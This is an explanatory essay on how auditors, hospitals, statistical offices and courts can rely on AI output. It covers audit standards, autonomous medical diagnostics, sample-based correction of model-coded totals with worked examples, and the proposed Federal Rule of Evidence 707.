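The PCAOB has not published a comparable procedure for certifying AI tools. Its *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) updated AS 1105, the standard on audit evidence, to cover technology-assisted analysis, which means using software to analyse information in electronic form. The changes apply to financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. For companies that use the calendar year, they first affect the 2026 accounts.

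The revised standard focuses on the information that goes into an analysis. Suppose a company gives its auditor a computer file of purchase orders from customers. The auditor must understand where the orders came from and how the company received, stored and processed them, and must test either whether the company altered them or the controls that should prevent improper changes. For information that the company itself produced, the auditor tests its accuracy and completeness, or the controls over them. If the auditor uses one procedure for two purposes, such as finding risks and testing transactions, the procedure must achieve both.

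These requirements would help expose a company that altered its purchase orders before an AI tool analysed them, but they help an auditor less when the tool misinterprets genuine orders. The auditor still has a general duty to obtain enough reliable evidence, but the PCAOB expressly left issues specific to AI, and how a firm evaluates its tools, out of the amendments. It treats that evaluation as part of a firm's quality control system. According to the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, amendments to its quality control standard, QC 1000, take effect on December 15, 2026.

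One group of investors wanted the PCAOB to go further and require auditors to use certain analytical tools, hoping to catch more fraud. The PCAOB declined, partly because a rule naming today's technology could soon be out of date. Other commenters had warned that such a rule could disadvantage smaller audit firms.

In June 2026 the PCAOB (2026) asked the public, for the first time, which subjects its future standards and research should cover. *Firms (and Some Guy Obsessed With China) Have Weighed in*, an accounting news article from Going Concern, quotes what the four largest audit firms wrote about AI. PwC called the use of AI by companies and auditors "the board's foremost priority". EY opposed "broad or prescriptive standard setting" for now. Deloitte proposed practical guidance first, with possible changes to standards after research into where the gaps are. KPMG also preferred staff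 guidance in the near term and wanted an AI task force.

These firms would have to comply with any new rules, so they have an interest in keeping them loose. Their argument is still reasonable, because a detailed test written for the models of 2024 would suit today's agents badly. But guidance usually lets each firm decide how good a tool must be, and an investor who reads two audit reports cannot tell which firm set the higher standard.

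The PCAOB has so far done what the firms recommended. Its agenda lists no separate standard on AI, and its staff plan to write guidance on "super intelligence", the board's current term for AI. The guidance would cover auditors' use of AI and how a company's use of it in financial reporting affects the audit.

### When the company's own figures come from AI

An auditor may have to assess a company's own AI system, such as the model a bank uses to estimate its loan-loss provision. *AS 2501*, the PCAOB's standard on accounting estimates, requires an auditor who tests how the bank made its estimate to evaluate the methods, data and significant assumptions.

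The method must comply with accounting rules and suit the kind of loans involved. If the bank has changed it since last year, the auditor must find out why and judge whether the change was appropriate. Replacing one model with another would probably count as a change. The auditor also checks whether the data are accurate, complete and relevant, whether the bank uses them consistently elsewhere in its accounts, and whether their source has changed.

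The assumptions are the hardest part. The PCAOB ordinarily regards an assumption as significant if a small change in it can greatly alter the estimate. The default probability qualifies, since raising it from 2% to 3% increased the bank's provision by half. In a traditional calculation, the auditor can read the assumption in a spreadsheet and ask what supports it. But a machine-learning model may derive the probability from thousands of learned values that mean little on their own. The auditor can still vary the unemployment forecast or the borrowers' incomes and check whether the result moves in a sensible direction.

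The auditor can check the estimate without examining how the model works, either by making a separate estimate or by looking at later defaults. Later defaults become weaker evidence as time passes, because a borrower who defaults in October may have been sound the previous December. Either way, the result applies to one estimate in one year's accounts, and the auditor has to examine the estimate again the next year.

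Companies have more general advice on controlling their own AI systems. Most US listed companies use the internal control framework of the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a group sponsored by five accounting and auditing bodies. COSO published its AI guidance on February 23, 2026, according to KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026). The guidance, *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), applies the existing framework to AI and advises companies to treat AI output as "claims requiring validation".

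COSO wants every AI tool to have a named owner with the authority to change it and responsibility for the results. It also wants companies to control changes to prompts and thresholds as strictly as changes to other system settings, since rewording one prompt could alter thousands of entries. It suggests using several independent models to check one another, which can expose inconsistencies but not errors that the models share.

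COSO sorts AI systems into eight types by what they do. One type matches supplier invoices to purchase orders, another makes forecasts, and another summarises long documents such as new regulations. This lets a company keep the same controls when it changes supplier. But the categories are much broader than the FRC's use cases. Forecasts of customer demand and of loan defaults both belong to the type that covers judgement and forecasting, yet testing a model on one would show very little about how well it does the other.

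### Results that enter the record unread

If testing a tool can justify less review of its output, a good enough test result might justify none. Hospital laboratories accepted this long before language models existed. In autoverification, a computer releases a blood test result to the patient's record without any staff looking at it, provided the result passes a set of rules. The software checks that the analyser reported no fault and that damaged blood cells or other substances in the sample have not interfered with the test. It also compares the result with the patient's earlier ones and looks for physically implausible values. A laboratory scientist examines any result that fails.

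Krasowski and colleagues (2014), in *Autoverification in a Core Clinical Chemistry Laboratory at an Academic Medical Center*, described thirteen years of autoverification at one US hospital. The share of results that the laboratory released automatically rose from 40% to 99.5% as staff added and refined the rules. The rules also caught some very rare errors, such as a reading for albumin that was higher than the reading for total protein, which includes albumin. A tired person scanning hundreds of normal results could easily miss such an error.

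The international standard for medical laboratories, ISO 15189, requires a laboratory to approve and validate its criteria for releasing results automatically, known as autoverification, before using them. The laboratory must check the criteria again after any change that might affect them, and must be able to suspend automatic release quickly. This routine practice closely resembles certification for a use case. It is good evidence that institutions can safely accept records nobody has read, but the evidence is weaker for records written by a language model, because autoverification usually relies on fixed rules that a tester can check one by one.

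Screening for diabetic retinopathy comes closer, because its software has learned from examples. Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and early treatment can prevent blindness. Many patients never have the yearly eye examination that would detect the damage. IDx-DR, a system now sold as LumineticsCore, analyses photographs of the retina in an ordinary doctor's office, and no eye doctor has to look at them before it gives a result. It reports either that the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see a specialist, or that the patient should be tested again in a year.

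*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) reports the main trial, which enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten US primary care sites. Office staff with no experience of photographing eyes operated the system after brief training. Professional photographers then took more extensive images of the same patients, and specialists at an independent reading centre graded these images to provide the reference diagnosis.

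Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. The system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, against goals of 85% and 82.5% that the researchers had set in advance. It missed 25 of the 198 patients who had more than mild disease. It gave no result for about 4% of patients because their photographs were not good enough.

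The trial tested the whole system in the setting where clinics would use it, including with inexperienced operators, so it is far more informative than a test on ideal images. Its lead author had founded the company that makes the system, which made the independent grading especially important. Missing about one case in eight is more acceptable than it may sound for a system that works alone, because many of these patients would otherwise have had no examination at all, and the yearly repeat gives the system another chance to find the disease.

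The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the system in April 2018 only for adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and only with one particular camera. Two other companies, Eyenuk and AEYE Health, have since obtained US authorisation for similar systems, and doctors have had a dedicated billing code for such tests since 2021.

Unusually, the manufacturer, Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the system's diagnostic errors when a clinic uses it as authorised, and carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association adopted a policy in 2019 that developers of autonomous AI should do this. The clinic remains responsible for its own part, such as following up a referral. This arrangement removes much of the unfairness that Elish described, because a family doctor who cannot read retinal photographs does not have to answer for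 a diagnosis based on them.

Autonomous reporting of chest X-rays is at an earlier stage. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained the European safety mark for ChestLink, which issues a final report when it classifies an X-ray as normal with high confidence and leaves all other images to a radiologist. In the United States, most cleared chest X-ray software flags urgent images or assists the radiologist, who still issues the report.

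Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, ran a commercial tool of this kind on past X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Three chest radiologists supplied the reference diagnosis. The tool correctly withheld a "normal" report for 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal images, a sensitivity of 99.1%, and for 616 of 617 with critical findings. The hospitals' original reports had identified 72.3% of the abnormal images and 93.5% of the critical ones. That comparison probably overstates the tool's advantage, since radiologists may deliberately leave out an old or trivial abnormality.

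Because of this caution, the tool cleared only 120 of the 429 normal images. Those 120 were 7.8% of all the X-rays in the study, so the tool could do little of the work. A hospital could clear more by lowering the confidence it requires, but the tool would then miss more disease. The study also used old images, so it could not show what would happen to patients whose X-rays no radiologist had seen.

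In each of these medical cases, the machine chooses from a short list of possible answers, and testers can compare its choice with a reference. Doubtful cases go to a person. A clinical note has no such list, and two physicians could write different but acceptable notes about the same visit. A hospital could still test a scribe for invented diagnoses or missing allergies, but showing that its notes are good enough to file unread would be much harder.

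### Can a firm be trusted to test its own tool?

Under the FRC's approach, the audit firm that builds or buys a tool also certifies it. The firm defines the use case, decides how many errors it will tolerate and chooses when to test again. A firm that has spent heavily on a tool has a reason to make the test easy. It might leave out badly scanned contracts, for example, and report a higher success rate than audit teams will get in practice. The FRC found earlier that none of six large firms monitored how automated tools affected audit quality, which suggests that firms do not always check a tool after certifying it.

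Defenders of self-certification can answer that it at least leaves something for an outsider to inspect. FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) sets out what a firm should document on the audit file and what it may keep centrally, and applies the same principles whether the firm built the tool or bought it. An inspector can ask for the test cases and see that they included no bad scans. It is much harder to reconstruct what an auditor was thinking when they approved a summary. According to RPC, the FRC has also announced an Audit Tech and AI Sandbox, in which firms can try out real uses with input from the regulator. But this answer depends on the quality of the inspections, and the FRC plans fewer formal ones.

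A second objection is that firms cannot examine much of what they certify, because suppliers withhold training data and other details. COSO adds that customers may know little about when and how a supplier updates its model. Training data matter to a tester because they may include the test material. If a firm tests a tool on published annual reports, good results may partly reflect information about those companies in the training data.

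Testing the output partly solves this. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, because trials have shown their effects. A firm can also avoid the problem of remembered answers by testing on confidential contracts that the supplier could not have used for training.

Rare errors are harder to test for. If a tool makes no mistakes on 300 randomly chosen contracts, the tester can be 95% confident only that its true error rate is below about 1%, because a tool with a 1% error rate would have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of getting all 300 right. A firm that then runs the tool on 50,000 similar contracts could still face nearly 500 errors. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the firm would need a test of about 3,000 contracts without a mistake, and an expert would have to read every one to know the right answers.

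Knowing how a tool works could reduce the need for such large tests, and a third party may be able to see what a supplier will not show its customers. The FRC says that third-party assurance can provide valuable information about a component or a whole tool, but that a firm may still want to run its own tests for its intended use. For example, an outside reviewer might confirm that a supplier controls its updates and tests its model thoroughly without having tested the model on a lease.

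## The view that a checked random sample should support the published figure

An institution that certifies a tool in advance has to assume the tool will work about as well in use as it did in the tests. Statisticians can avoid that assumption when all they need is a total. They let a model code every answer, have experts code a random sample of the same answers, and adjust the model's total by the net error the experts find. The statisticians do not have to trust the model or know how it works. A bad model makes the corrected total less precise but does not push it systematically up or down.

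### Why a random draw can earn trust

The idea comes from design-based inference, the traditional foundation of official surveys. The statistician treats every answer, and its correct code, as a fixed fact, so the only randomness is in which answers are sampled. Because the statistician chose how to draw the sample, they know how likely each answer was to be included and can work out how far the estimate is likely to fall from the truth. They don't need a theory of how care workers describe their jobs or how a model interprets the descriptions.

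The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that governments came to rely on numbers partly because numbers offered "mechanical objectivity". Officials could defend a decision by pointing to the rules they had followed, whereas relying on their own judgement would have invited attack. A random sample offers this kind of defence because an outsider can check how the office drew it and repeat the arithmetic. A language model is a machine, but it gives officials much less protection because nobody can state the rule by which it coded one "support worker" as a carer and another as a teaching assistant. Checking a random sample of the model's codes restores a rule that outsiders can follow.

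Survey statisticians have combined models with random samples since the 1970s. Machine learning researchers arrived at the same method in 2023 and named it prediction-powered inference (PPI). Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, showed that the basic PPI formula for an average is identical to one that survey statisticians published in 1976. PPI attracted machine learning researchers because it guarantees a valid result however poor the predictions are, but this guarantee was already the defining property of the older method.

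### An accurate model can give a bad total

Statistics Netherlands wanted to know how many Dutch businesses run online platforms, and trained a model to recognise them from the text of their websites. *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (Puts, Salgado and Daas, 2024) reports a test in which the model was correct about 90% of the time but estimated the number of platforms at 2,991, when the true number was 69.

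The estimate was too high because platforms made up only about 0.2% of businesses with websites, so almost every site the model read was an ordinary one. A model that wrongly flags one ordinary site in ten will flag about 3,000 in every 30,000, and these far outnumber the real platforms. The training data made the error worse because about half of the examples were platforms. The statisticians adjusted the model for how rare platforms are and combined the results of up to ten models. Accuracy rose to 99.3%, and the estimate fell to 306, still more than four times too high.

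Errors can also cancel out. A model that wrongly counts 500 people as care workers and misses 500 actual care workers still gives the right total. Its accuracy figure would be the same if all 1,000 errors went in one direction, so the office needs to know how many go each way.

### A worked example

Suppose a survey has 10,000 answers about people's jobs, and a model codes 1,200 of them as care workers. Experts code a random sample of 400 without seeing the model's codes.

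| | Model: care worker | Model: other job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experts: care worker** | 37 | 7 | 44 |
| **Experts: other job** | 11 | 345 | 356 |
| **Total** | 48 | 352 | 400 |

The model missed 7 care workers and wrongly included 11 other people, so it counted 4 too many in the sample. Each sampled answer stands for 25 answers in the survey, so the model probably counted about 100 too many overall. The corrected total is 1,100.

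This is the difference estimator. In general form:

T = Σ ŷₖ + Σ wₖ(yₖ − ŷₖ)

T is the estimated true total. For each answer k, ŷₖ is 1 if the model codes it as a care worker and 0 if not, and yₖ is the experts' code for the same answer. The first sum covers all the answers and the second covers only the sample. The difference yₖ − ŷₖ, called the residual, is 1 for a care worker the model missed, −1 for someone it wrongly included, and 0 where the model and the experts agree. The weight wₖ is 1 divided by the answer's chance of selection. Here that chance is 4%, so every weight is 25, and T = 1,200 + 25 × (7 − 11) = 1,100.

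A different random sample would have given a somewhat different answer. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For a simple random sample of n answers out of N, it is about N × S/√n, where S is the standard deviation of the residuals. In the example S is 0.212, which gives a standard error of about 106. (The exact formula includes a finite-population correction, which would lower this by 2% because the experts checked 4% of all the answers.)

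The office could have ignored the model and scaled up the experts' 44 care workers. That also gives 1,100, but with a standard error of about 156. To get a standard error of 106 without the model, the experts would have had to code about 870 answers, so using the model saved them more than half the work. A better model would save more because its residuals would be smaller. A very bad one could make the estimate less precise than the experts' sample alone. Mozer describes a refinement that prevents this by giving the model's predictions less weight when they are less informative. In the example, the best weight is about 0.75, which lowers the standard error to 98.

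A 95% confidence interval, about two standard errors either way, runs from roughly 890 to 1,310. The model's original figure of 1,200 lies well inside it, so the sample does not prove that the model overcounts. The office gains a published figure with a stated margin of error, which the model alone could not supply.

That margin covers only error from the coding. If the 10,000 people are themselves a random sample of the country, adding the usual survey error raises the standard error only to about 110. Offices that publish a margin for the survey but none for the coding could therefore be leaving out the larger source of error.

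### Correcting for the two error rates

The misclassification estimator reaches the total by another route, using the rate of each kind of error. Let O be the number of care workers the model observes among all N answers. Let s be the share of true care workers that it finds, and f the share of other people that it wrongly includes. If T is the true number of care workers, the model should find sT of them and wrongly add f(N − T) others, so O = sT + f(N − T). Rearranging gives:

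T = (O − fN)/(s − f)

In the example, O is 1,200 and N is 10,000. The experts' sample gives s = 37/44, or 0.841, and f = 11/356, or 0.031. The formula becomes (1,200 − 309)/0.810, which is again 1,100.

The methods agree exactly because the model happened to code 12% of answers as care workers in both the sample and the whole survey. If it had coded 1,300 answers that way in the whole survey, with the same sample, the difference estimator would have given 1,200 and the misclassification estimator about 1,224. With a fresh random sample, the difference estimator is the better choice here because the misclassification estimator has a standard error of about 126.

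The misclassification estimator is more useful when the office cannot afford a fresh sample. *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (Meertens, Diks and colleagues, 2021) treats new expert coding in every period as too expensive in practice, and examines what happens when an office reuses an old sample. Suppose the true number of care workers rises to 1,500 by the next quarter and the model's two error rates stay the same. The model will then count about 1,524. Subtracting last quarter's correction of 100 gives 1,424, which is too low, while the misclassification estimator gives the correct figure of 1,500.

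Meertens and colleagues compared it with the calibration estimator, which uses the share of cases under each model-assigned code that experts judged to be correctly coded. With a fresh random sample, the calibration estimator always has the smaller average error. With the old sample, it would give a new total of about 1,343, and a larger old sample would not remove the bias.

Reusing a sample is safe only while s and f stay the same. They may change if the supplier updates the model, or if the office gives it a different kind of text, such as the brief job titles that people write on tax forms. The office then needs new expert codes.

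The office also has to be careful about using the same sample to train a model and to measure its errors. A model trained on the experts' 400 codes might memorise them, so its measured errors would be zero and the total would look perfect. Dagdoug and Haziza (2026), in *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling*, recommend cross-fitting. The office splits the sample into parts, trains the model on all but one, measures its errors on the part left out, and repeats this until every part has been left out once. An office that uses a ready-made language model avoids most of this problem, unless its staff keep rewording the prompt until the model does well on the same 400 codes.

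### How statistical offices code jobs

Offices already use parts of this method, but they use expert samples mostly to judge whether coding is good enough, and less often to correct a total. For the 2021 census of England and Wales, software coded 65.3% of occupations by matching people's written answers against lists of known job titles, and expert coders handled the rest. The Office for National Statistics then checked 1% of the coded records and put the quality of occupation coding at 97.1%, against a target of 89%. The remaining 3% could still have distorted the totals if most of the errors moved people in the same direction, for example from care work into nursing. An office that has paid for such a sample could also use it to correct its totals.

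The Office for National Statistics (ONS) has also tried machine learning for this task. The model gives each code a probability, and the office sends answers below a set confidence threshold to a clerk. The ONS paper *Automated coding of Standard Industrial and Occupational Classifications (SIC/SOC)* reports that, with a threshold of 0.6, a fairly simple model coded 73% of census occupations, and 95% of those codes were correct. The existing matching tool coded 62% of the same answers, with 86% correct. Without any threshold, the model was right 84% of the time. This implies that it was right on only about half of the answers below the threshold, so the threshold picked out the hard cases quite well.

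The gain was especially large for care workers. The model identified 96.6% of them in the census test, compared with 40.5% for the matching tool. But on a survey of coronavirus infections, it identified only 52% of bookkeepers and payroll staff, while the matching tool identified 70%. A single accuracy figure for the whole survey would not have shown that the model did worse on this group.

The US Census Bureau has gone further and uses a language model in live production. Its American Community Survey collects over two million descriptions of jobs and industries a year. Clerks coded all of them until 2012, when an automatic coder took over part of the work, but about 70% of cases still went to clerks. *From Legacy Autocoders to Large Language Models* (Beckhusen, Laughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacement introduced in late 2025. Contractors adapted Llama, a freely available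 model from Meta, using answers that clerks had coded in 2024. The adapted model can assign only codes from the official lists.

The bureau set the threshold at 0.82, which gives an error rate of about 6%, the most it allows its clerks. The computer assigns both the job and the industry code in 52% of cases, up from 28%, so clerks receive about 500,000 fewer cases a year. The new coder takes around six hours to run, while the old one took 20 minutes, but the extra time is small compared with the work saved.

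Holding the model to the clerks' standard is fair, but that standard does not show how errors affect the totals. At a 6% error rate, a million automatically coded cases would include about 60,000 with a mistake. Different clerks' mistakes may partly cancel out, while one model can make the same mistake thousands of times. At a conference reported in *Federal Statistics Enters the Age of AI* (Gerard, 2026), Lynda Laughlin, who heads the bureau's branch for these statistics, said agencies need to know where errors concentrate and how they affect the published figures.

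The clerks see only the cases where the model's confidence falls below a threshold, so they may correct thousands of codes without learning anything about the wrong codes it assigned confidently. To measure those errors, the office also has to send experts a random sample of the confident cases.

ONS's plans for Survey Assist have a similar gap. Its fixed set of expert-coded answers will not show how well the tool is coding this quarter's answers, which may describe new jobs or come from different people. ONS also plans to investigate jobs and industries that look over- or under-represented before it publishes, but an error can leave their shares looking normal. Clerks could not review every live code, but they could review a random sample. The sample's precision depends almost entirely on its size, so 400 checks would support a national total for a large occupation nearly as well with a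 million answers as with 10,000. That seems a reasonable amount of work for a survey that informs interest rates.

The Office for Statistics Regulation found in *State of the Statistical System 2026* (2026) that AI use in UK official statistics "remains limited" and consists mainly of research, testing and administrative support. It also found that nobody has an overall view of how much statistics producers use AI. The regulator expects producers to apply the Code of Practice to AI as they would to any other statistical method, and is updating its guidance on models to cover AI. It recommended that the National Statistician's Office set out clearly how existing standards apply to AI.

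Other countries have used automated coding on a large scale for some time. Johnson and Williams report in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Official Statistics* that Canada's 2021 census used language-processing software to code almost seven million written answers that its standard look-up system could not handle, saving about $4 million.

### What a quality report should add

Statistical offices already publish reports on the quality of their figures, covering matters such as sampling error and missing answers. One recent proposal would add five kinds of information wherever AI helped to produce a figure:

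- **Training data.** The office describes where the data came from, whom they cover and how they may be biased. If a supplier keeps this secret, the office states what it does not know.
- **Transparency.** Readers learn which steps the office has automated, what confidence threshold sends a case to a person, and how staff correct the output.
- **Validation.** The office compares the tool with expert codes in every production cycle, and reports results for separate groups as well as overall.
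- **Uncertainty.** The report separates the error that comes from surveying only some people from the error that comes from the model, as far as the office can tell them apart.
- **Reproducibility.** The office records the model version, prompts and settings, and where possible keeps the old version available, so that it can produce last year's figure again.

A checked random sample would provide most of what is needed to meet the validation and uncertainty requirements. The other three requirements mainly help statisticians find out why a figure is wrong. An office could document its training data and prompts perfectly and still publish a wrong figure, such as 2,991 platforms.

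UNECE's framework for responsible AI in official statistics (2025) is broader. It covers transparency, accountability, human oversight and risk management, and treats explainability as a core requirement. That requirement is in some tension with the sampling view, which appeals largely because it lets the office correct a model it does not understand. But explanations are still useful because, as Mozer points out, it is harder to work out where and why errors differ between groups when the model is a black box.

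Germany's statistical office doubts that it needs a separate ethical framework for AI. In *On the Interplay of Legal Requirements, Quality Aspects and Ethical Risks*, Dumpert (2025) examined six risks, including incorrect statistics, leaks of personal data and the transfer of responsibility to an algorithm, and concluded that existing law and quality rules deal adequately with all of them except environmental harm. In law, the office always acts, using the algorithm as a tool. German official statistics also has binding quality criteria for machine learning, including accuracy, robustness and reproducibility. This position is reasonable for an office that enforces those criteria, because general principles add little unless someone also measures the errors.

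### The total can be right when the entries are wrong

Correcting the number of care workers from 1,200 to 1,100 does not change any individual's code. The sample suggests that about 275 of the 1,200 people the model coded as care workers do other jobs, and that the model missed about 175 people who are care workers. Experts can fix the 18 errors they found, but about 430 others remain in the data, and nobody knows which records are wrong.

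Dumpert accepts this, arguing that a wrong code for one person is not critical as long as the statistic meets its accuracy requirements. That is right for a published total. The argument is weaker when a researcher later uses the same file to study care workers' pay, because nearly a quarter of the people in the group would not belong there. It would be unacceptable for an official to use the code to decide somebody's visa application.

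The correction also relies on the experts being right. It estimates the total they would have reached if they had coded all 10,000 answers themselves, so if they routinely count hospital assistants as care workers, the corrected total will include that mistake. Puts and colleagues object to calling human labels the "ground truth", since people misclassify things too. Having two experts code each answer separately and discuss their disagreements helps, but it costs more and does not remove a misunderstanding they share. Some answers are also too vague for anyone to code correctly.

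Some offices do not have the experts to check a sample. The standard codes do not cleanly separate England's adult social care workers from other workers, so the Office for National Statistics (ONS) tried to identify them from their written census answers. The researchers had no trained occupational coders, so they created most of their labels by linking people to a register of care providers and searching for key words. Two people reviewed 295 difficult cases by hand. The researchers also left unclear cases out of the training and test data, in which 61% of the records were care workers, far above their share of the workforce. ONS published the accuracy results but withheld any estimate of the number of care workers because the method was experimental. This was the right decision, because tests on clear cases with automatic labels could not have shown how far the national total was off.

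### Small groups get few checks

A random sample of 400 is enough for a large occupation in the country as a whole. But a town that supplied 200 of the 10,000 answers would contribute only about eight to the sample, probably including one care worker, so the office could not say anything useful about the model's errors there. If the office divided the country into 20 regions and wanted 400 checks in each, the experts would have to code 8,000 answers, and the model would save little work.

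Applying the national correction to every region can be misleading. Suppose a country has a northern and a southern half with 5,000 answers each, and the model overcounts care workers by 200 in the north and undercounts them by 100 in the south, so the national total is 100 too high. If the office subtracts 50 from each half, the national figure is right, but the north is still 150 too high and the south is now 150 too low. Mozer shows that more expert coding does not reduce this kind of error as long as the office pools it into one correction. The office needs to correct each group separately, which requires enough checks in each.

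An office can get more from a fixed number of checks by doing more of them where the model's errors vary most and weighting the results to match. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police reports of road crashes for mentions of pregnancy, uses this approach. It combines checks on many of the reports the model was unsure about with checks on random draws from those it had confidently accepted or rejected. The random draws are essential, but each error found in them can change the estimate a lot. If experts check one confident code in 100, each error they find counts as 100.

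The misclassification formula can give impossible results for very rare groups. Suppose that only 20 of the 10,000 people are beekeepers, and the model finds 17 of them but wrongly adds 1% of everyone else, for a count of 117. A sample of 400 should contain about four false beekeepers. If by chance it contains five, the estimate of f is about 1.25%, and the formula subtracts 125 from 117, which makes the estimated number of beekeepers negative. To avoid such results, *Counting the Uncounted* applied the correction only to reports that an earlier stage had picked out, about 78% of which were genuine.

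### Could auditors and hospitals borrow the method?

Auditing seems well suited to this approach, because the auditor's opinion concerns the accounts as a whole. Auditors have used difference estimation for decades to compare the amounts in a company's books with the amounts they find when they check a sample. An AI tool could add up the sales from all 50,000 of a company's invoices, and the auditor could check 400 at random against delivery records and use the results to correct the total.

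A random sample can mislead when errors are rare and very unequal in size, as they often are in accounts. If all 400 sampled invoices are correct, every residual is zero and so is the standard error, which wrongly implies that the total is certain. Up to about 0.75% of all the invoices could still be wrong, and one of them might be a fictitious sale worth $10 million. Auditors therefore often choose items in proportion to their value, so that a large invoice is more likely to enter the sample, and calculate an upper limit on the error. They also have to investigate signs of fraud, however small its effect on the total.

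The method fails for a loan-loss provision, because the correct answers do not exist until borrowers repay or default.

To count patients with a certain condition, a health service could let a model read every chart, have physicians read a random sample, and publish a total corrected using that sample, as in the count of care workers. A hospital could also have physicians compare 400 randomly chosen AI scribe notes with recordings of the visits. If five notes contained an invented finding, the hospital could estimate the rate at 1.25%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4% to 2.9%. A surgeon still could not use that rate to determine whether the allergy line in one patient's note is right.

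## The view that an outside body should test reliability first

People who hold this view worry about conflicts of interest. An audit firm that has spent heavily on a tool wants it to pass its tests, and an executive who signs the accounts may earn a larger bonus if profits look good. Even the checked random sample used to correct an office's figures usually comes from that office. So they think someone with nothing to gain should decide whether others may rely on a machine's output.

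Some outside bodies already test reliability first. The FDA reviewed the trial of the retinal screening system before clinics could use it, and the UK's statistics regulator decides which figures to accredit. Courts are the most complete example because a judge can keep a figure from the jury. The judge also hears from an opponent with a strong reason to look for faults, which a regulator cannot normally count on.

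### The test for human experts

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert witnesses in US federal courts. A party that calls a qualified expert must show the judge that, more likely than not:

- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury to decide the case;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- the testimony is the product of reliable principles and methods; and
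- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts.

Lawyers often call this the *Daubert* test, after the 1993 case in which the Supreme Court told judges what to look for, such as whether anyone has tested the method and how often it is wrong. New York and some other states still use an older test from *Frye v. United States* (1923), which requires a scientific method to be generally accepted in its field.

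Suppose a company sues a supplier over a late delivery and says it lost $3 million in sales. If an economist used a machine-learning model to calculate that figure and testifies to it, the judge can examine under Rule 702 whether the model was a sound basis for it. But the company might instead call an office manager who typed the sales data into the model and printed the answer. The manager offers no expert opinion, so the rule does not clearly apply.

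Other rules do little to fill this gap. Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that the hearsay rule probably does not cover AI output. His reason is that the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. A certificate can prove that a printout came from a particular system, but not that the system was right.

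### What Rule 707 would require

The committee's proposed solution was a new Rule 707. Daniel Capra, a Fordham law professor, drafts the committee's proposals as its reporter. Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* quotes his 2024 explanation of the basic idea, which is that if a human witness would have to pass the *Daubert* test, a machine should too.

The version published for comment in August 2025 had two sentences. The first covered machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert and that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. A court could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The second exempted the output of simple scientific instruments.

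The committee had voted eight to one to publish this text but stressed that publication created no presumption that the rule should be enacted, according to UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*. The May agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) records that the committee held two hearings in January 2026 and received more than 70 written comments. Five witnesses testified at the first hearing, and Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026) described the lawyers as sceptical.

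On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to advance the rule. Its members preferred a redraft that keeps the four requirements but applies them to "artificial intelligence" instead of everything machine-generated. A party would have to give the other side reasonable notice before offering AI output, and would normally have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate.

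The rule covers evidence offered without an expert, but a party would ordinarily need one to satisfy the judge, usually before the trial. The party could then show the jury the output alone. The committee admits in its draft note that the opponent may find such evidence harder to attack than a human expert's opinion. It suggests that the judge consider warning jurors not to assume that output is reliable just because a machine produced it.

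The note also says that a judge would examine whether the training data represent the people involved in the case and whether the validation tests resemble its circumstances. The judge would consider what records the system keeps, whether anyone can reproduce its output, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have had access to the system. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result, although good validation studies could justify admitting it. Much of this resembles the FRC's advice to audit firms, but here the party relying on the tool would have to persuade a judge that it had done this work.

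The committee agreed that the redraft would need a new round of public comment, and chose to consult technology experts first. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), the earliest any version could take effect was more than three years away.

The committee met again in Boston on October 15, 2026. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an opening panel on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings made with AI. Deepfakes raise a question of authenticity because a fake recording is not what its owner claims, whereas a damages estimate can truly come from a model and still be wrong. Under the committee's separate working draft on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), anyone challenging an item as an AI fabrication would first have to produce evidence for that claim. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic.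 Only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had seen a party challenge a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake.

Rule 707 may not have come any closer to adoption in Boston. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project.

### Is a new rule needed?

The law professor Andrea Roth made an early case for such tests in *Machine Testimony* (2017). A programmer's mistake or hidden assumption can mislead a jury that relies on a machine's output, much as a dishonest or confused witness can, but there is no witness for the jury to watch under questioning. Roth proposed reliability requirements like those for expert witnesses, and wanted opponents to be able to examine and test a machine before trial. The committee's draft note moves in this direction by making access for the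 opponent and independent evaluators part of the judge's inquiry.

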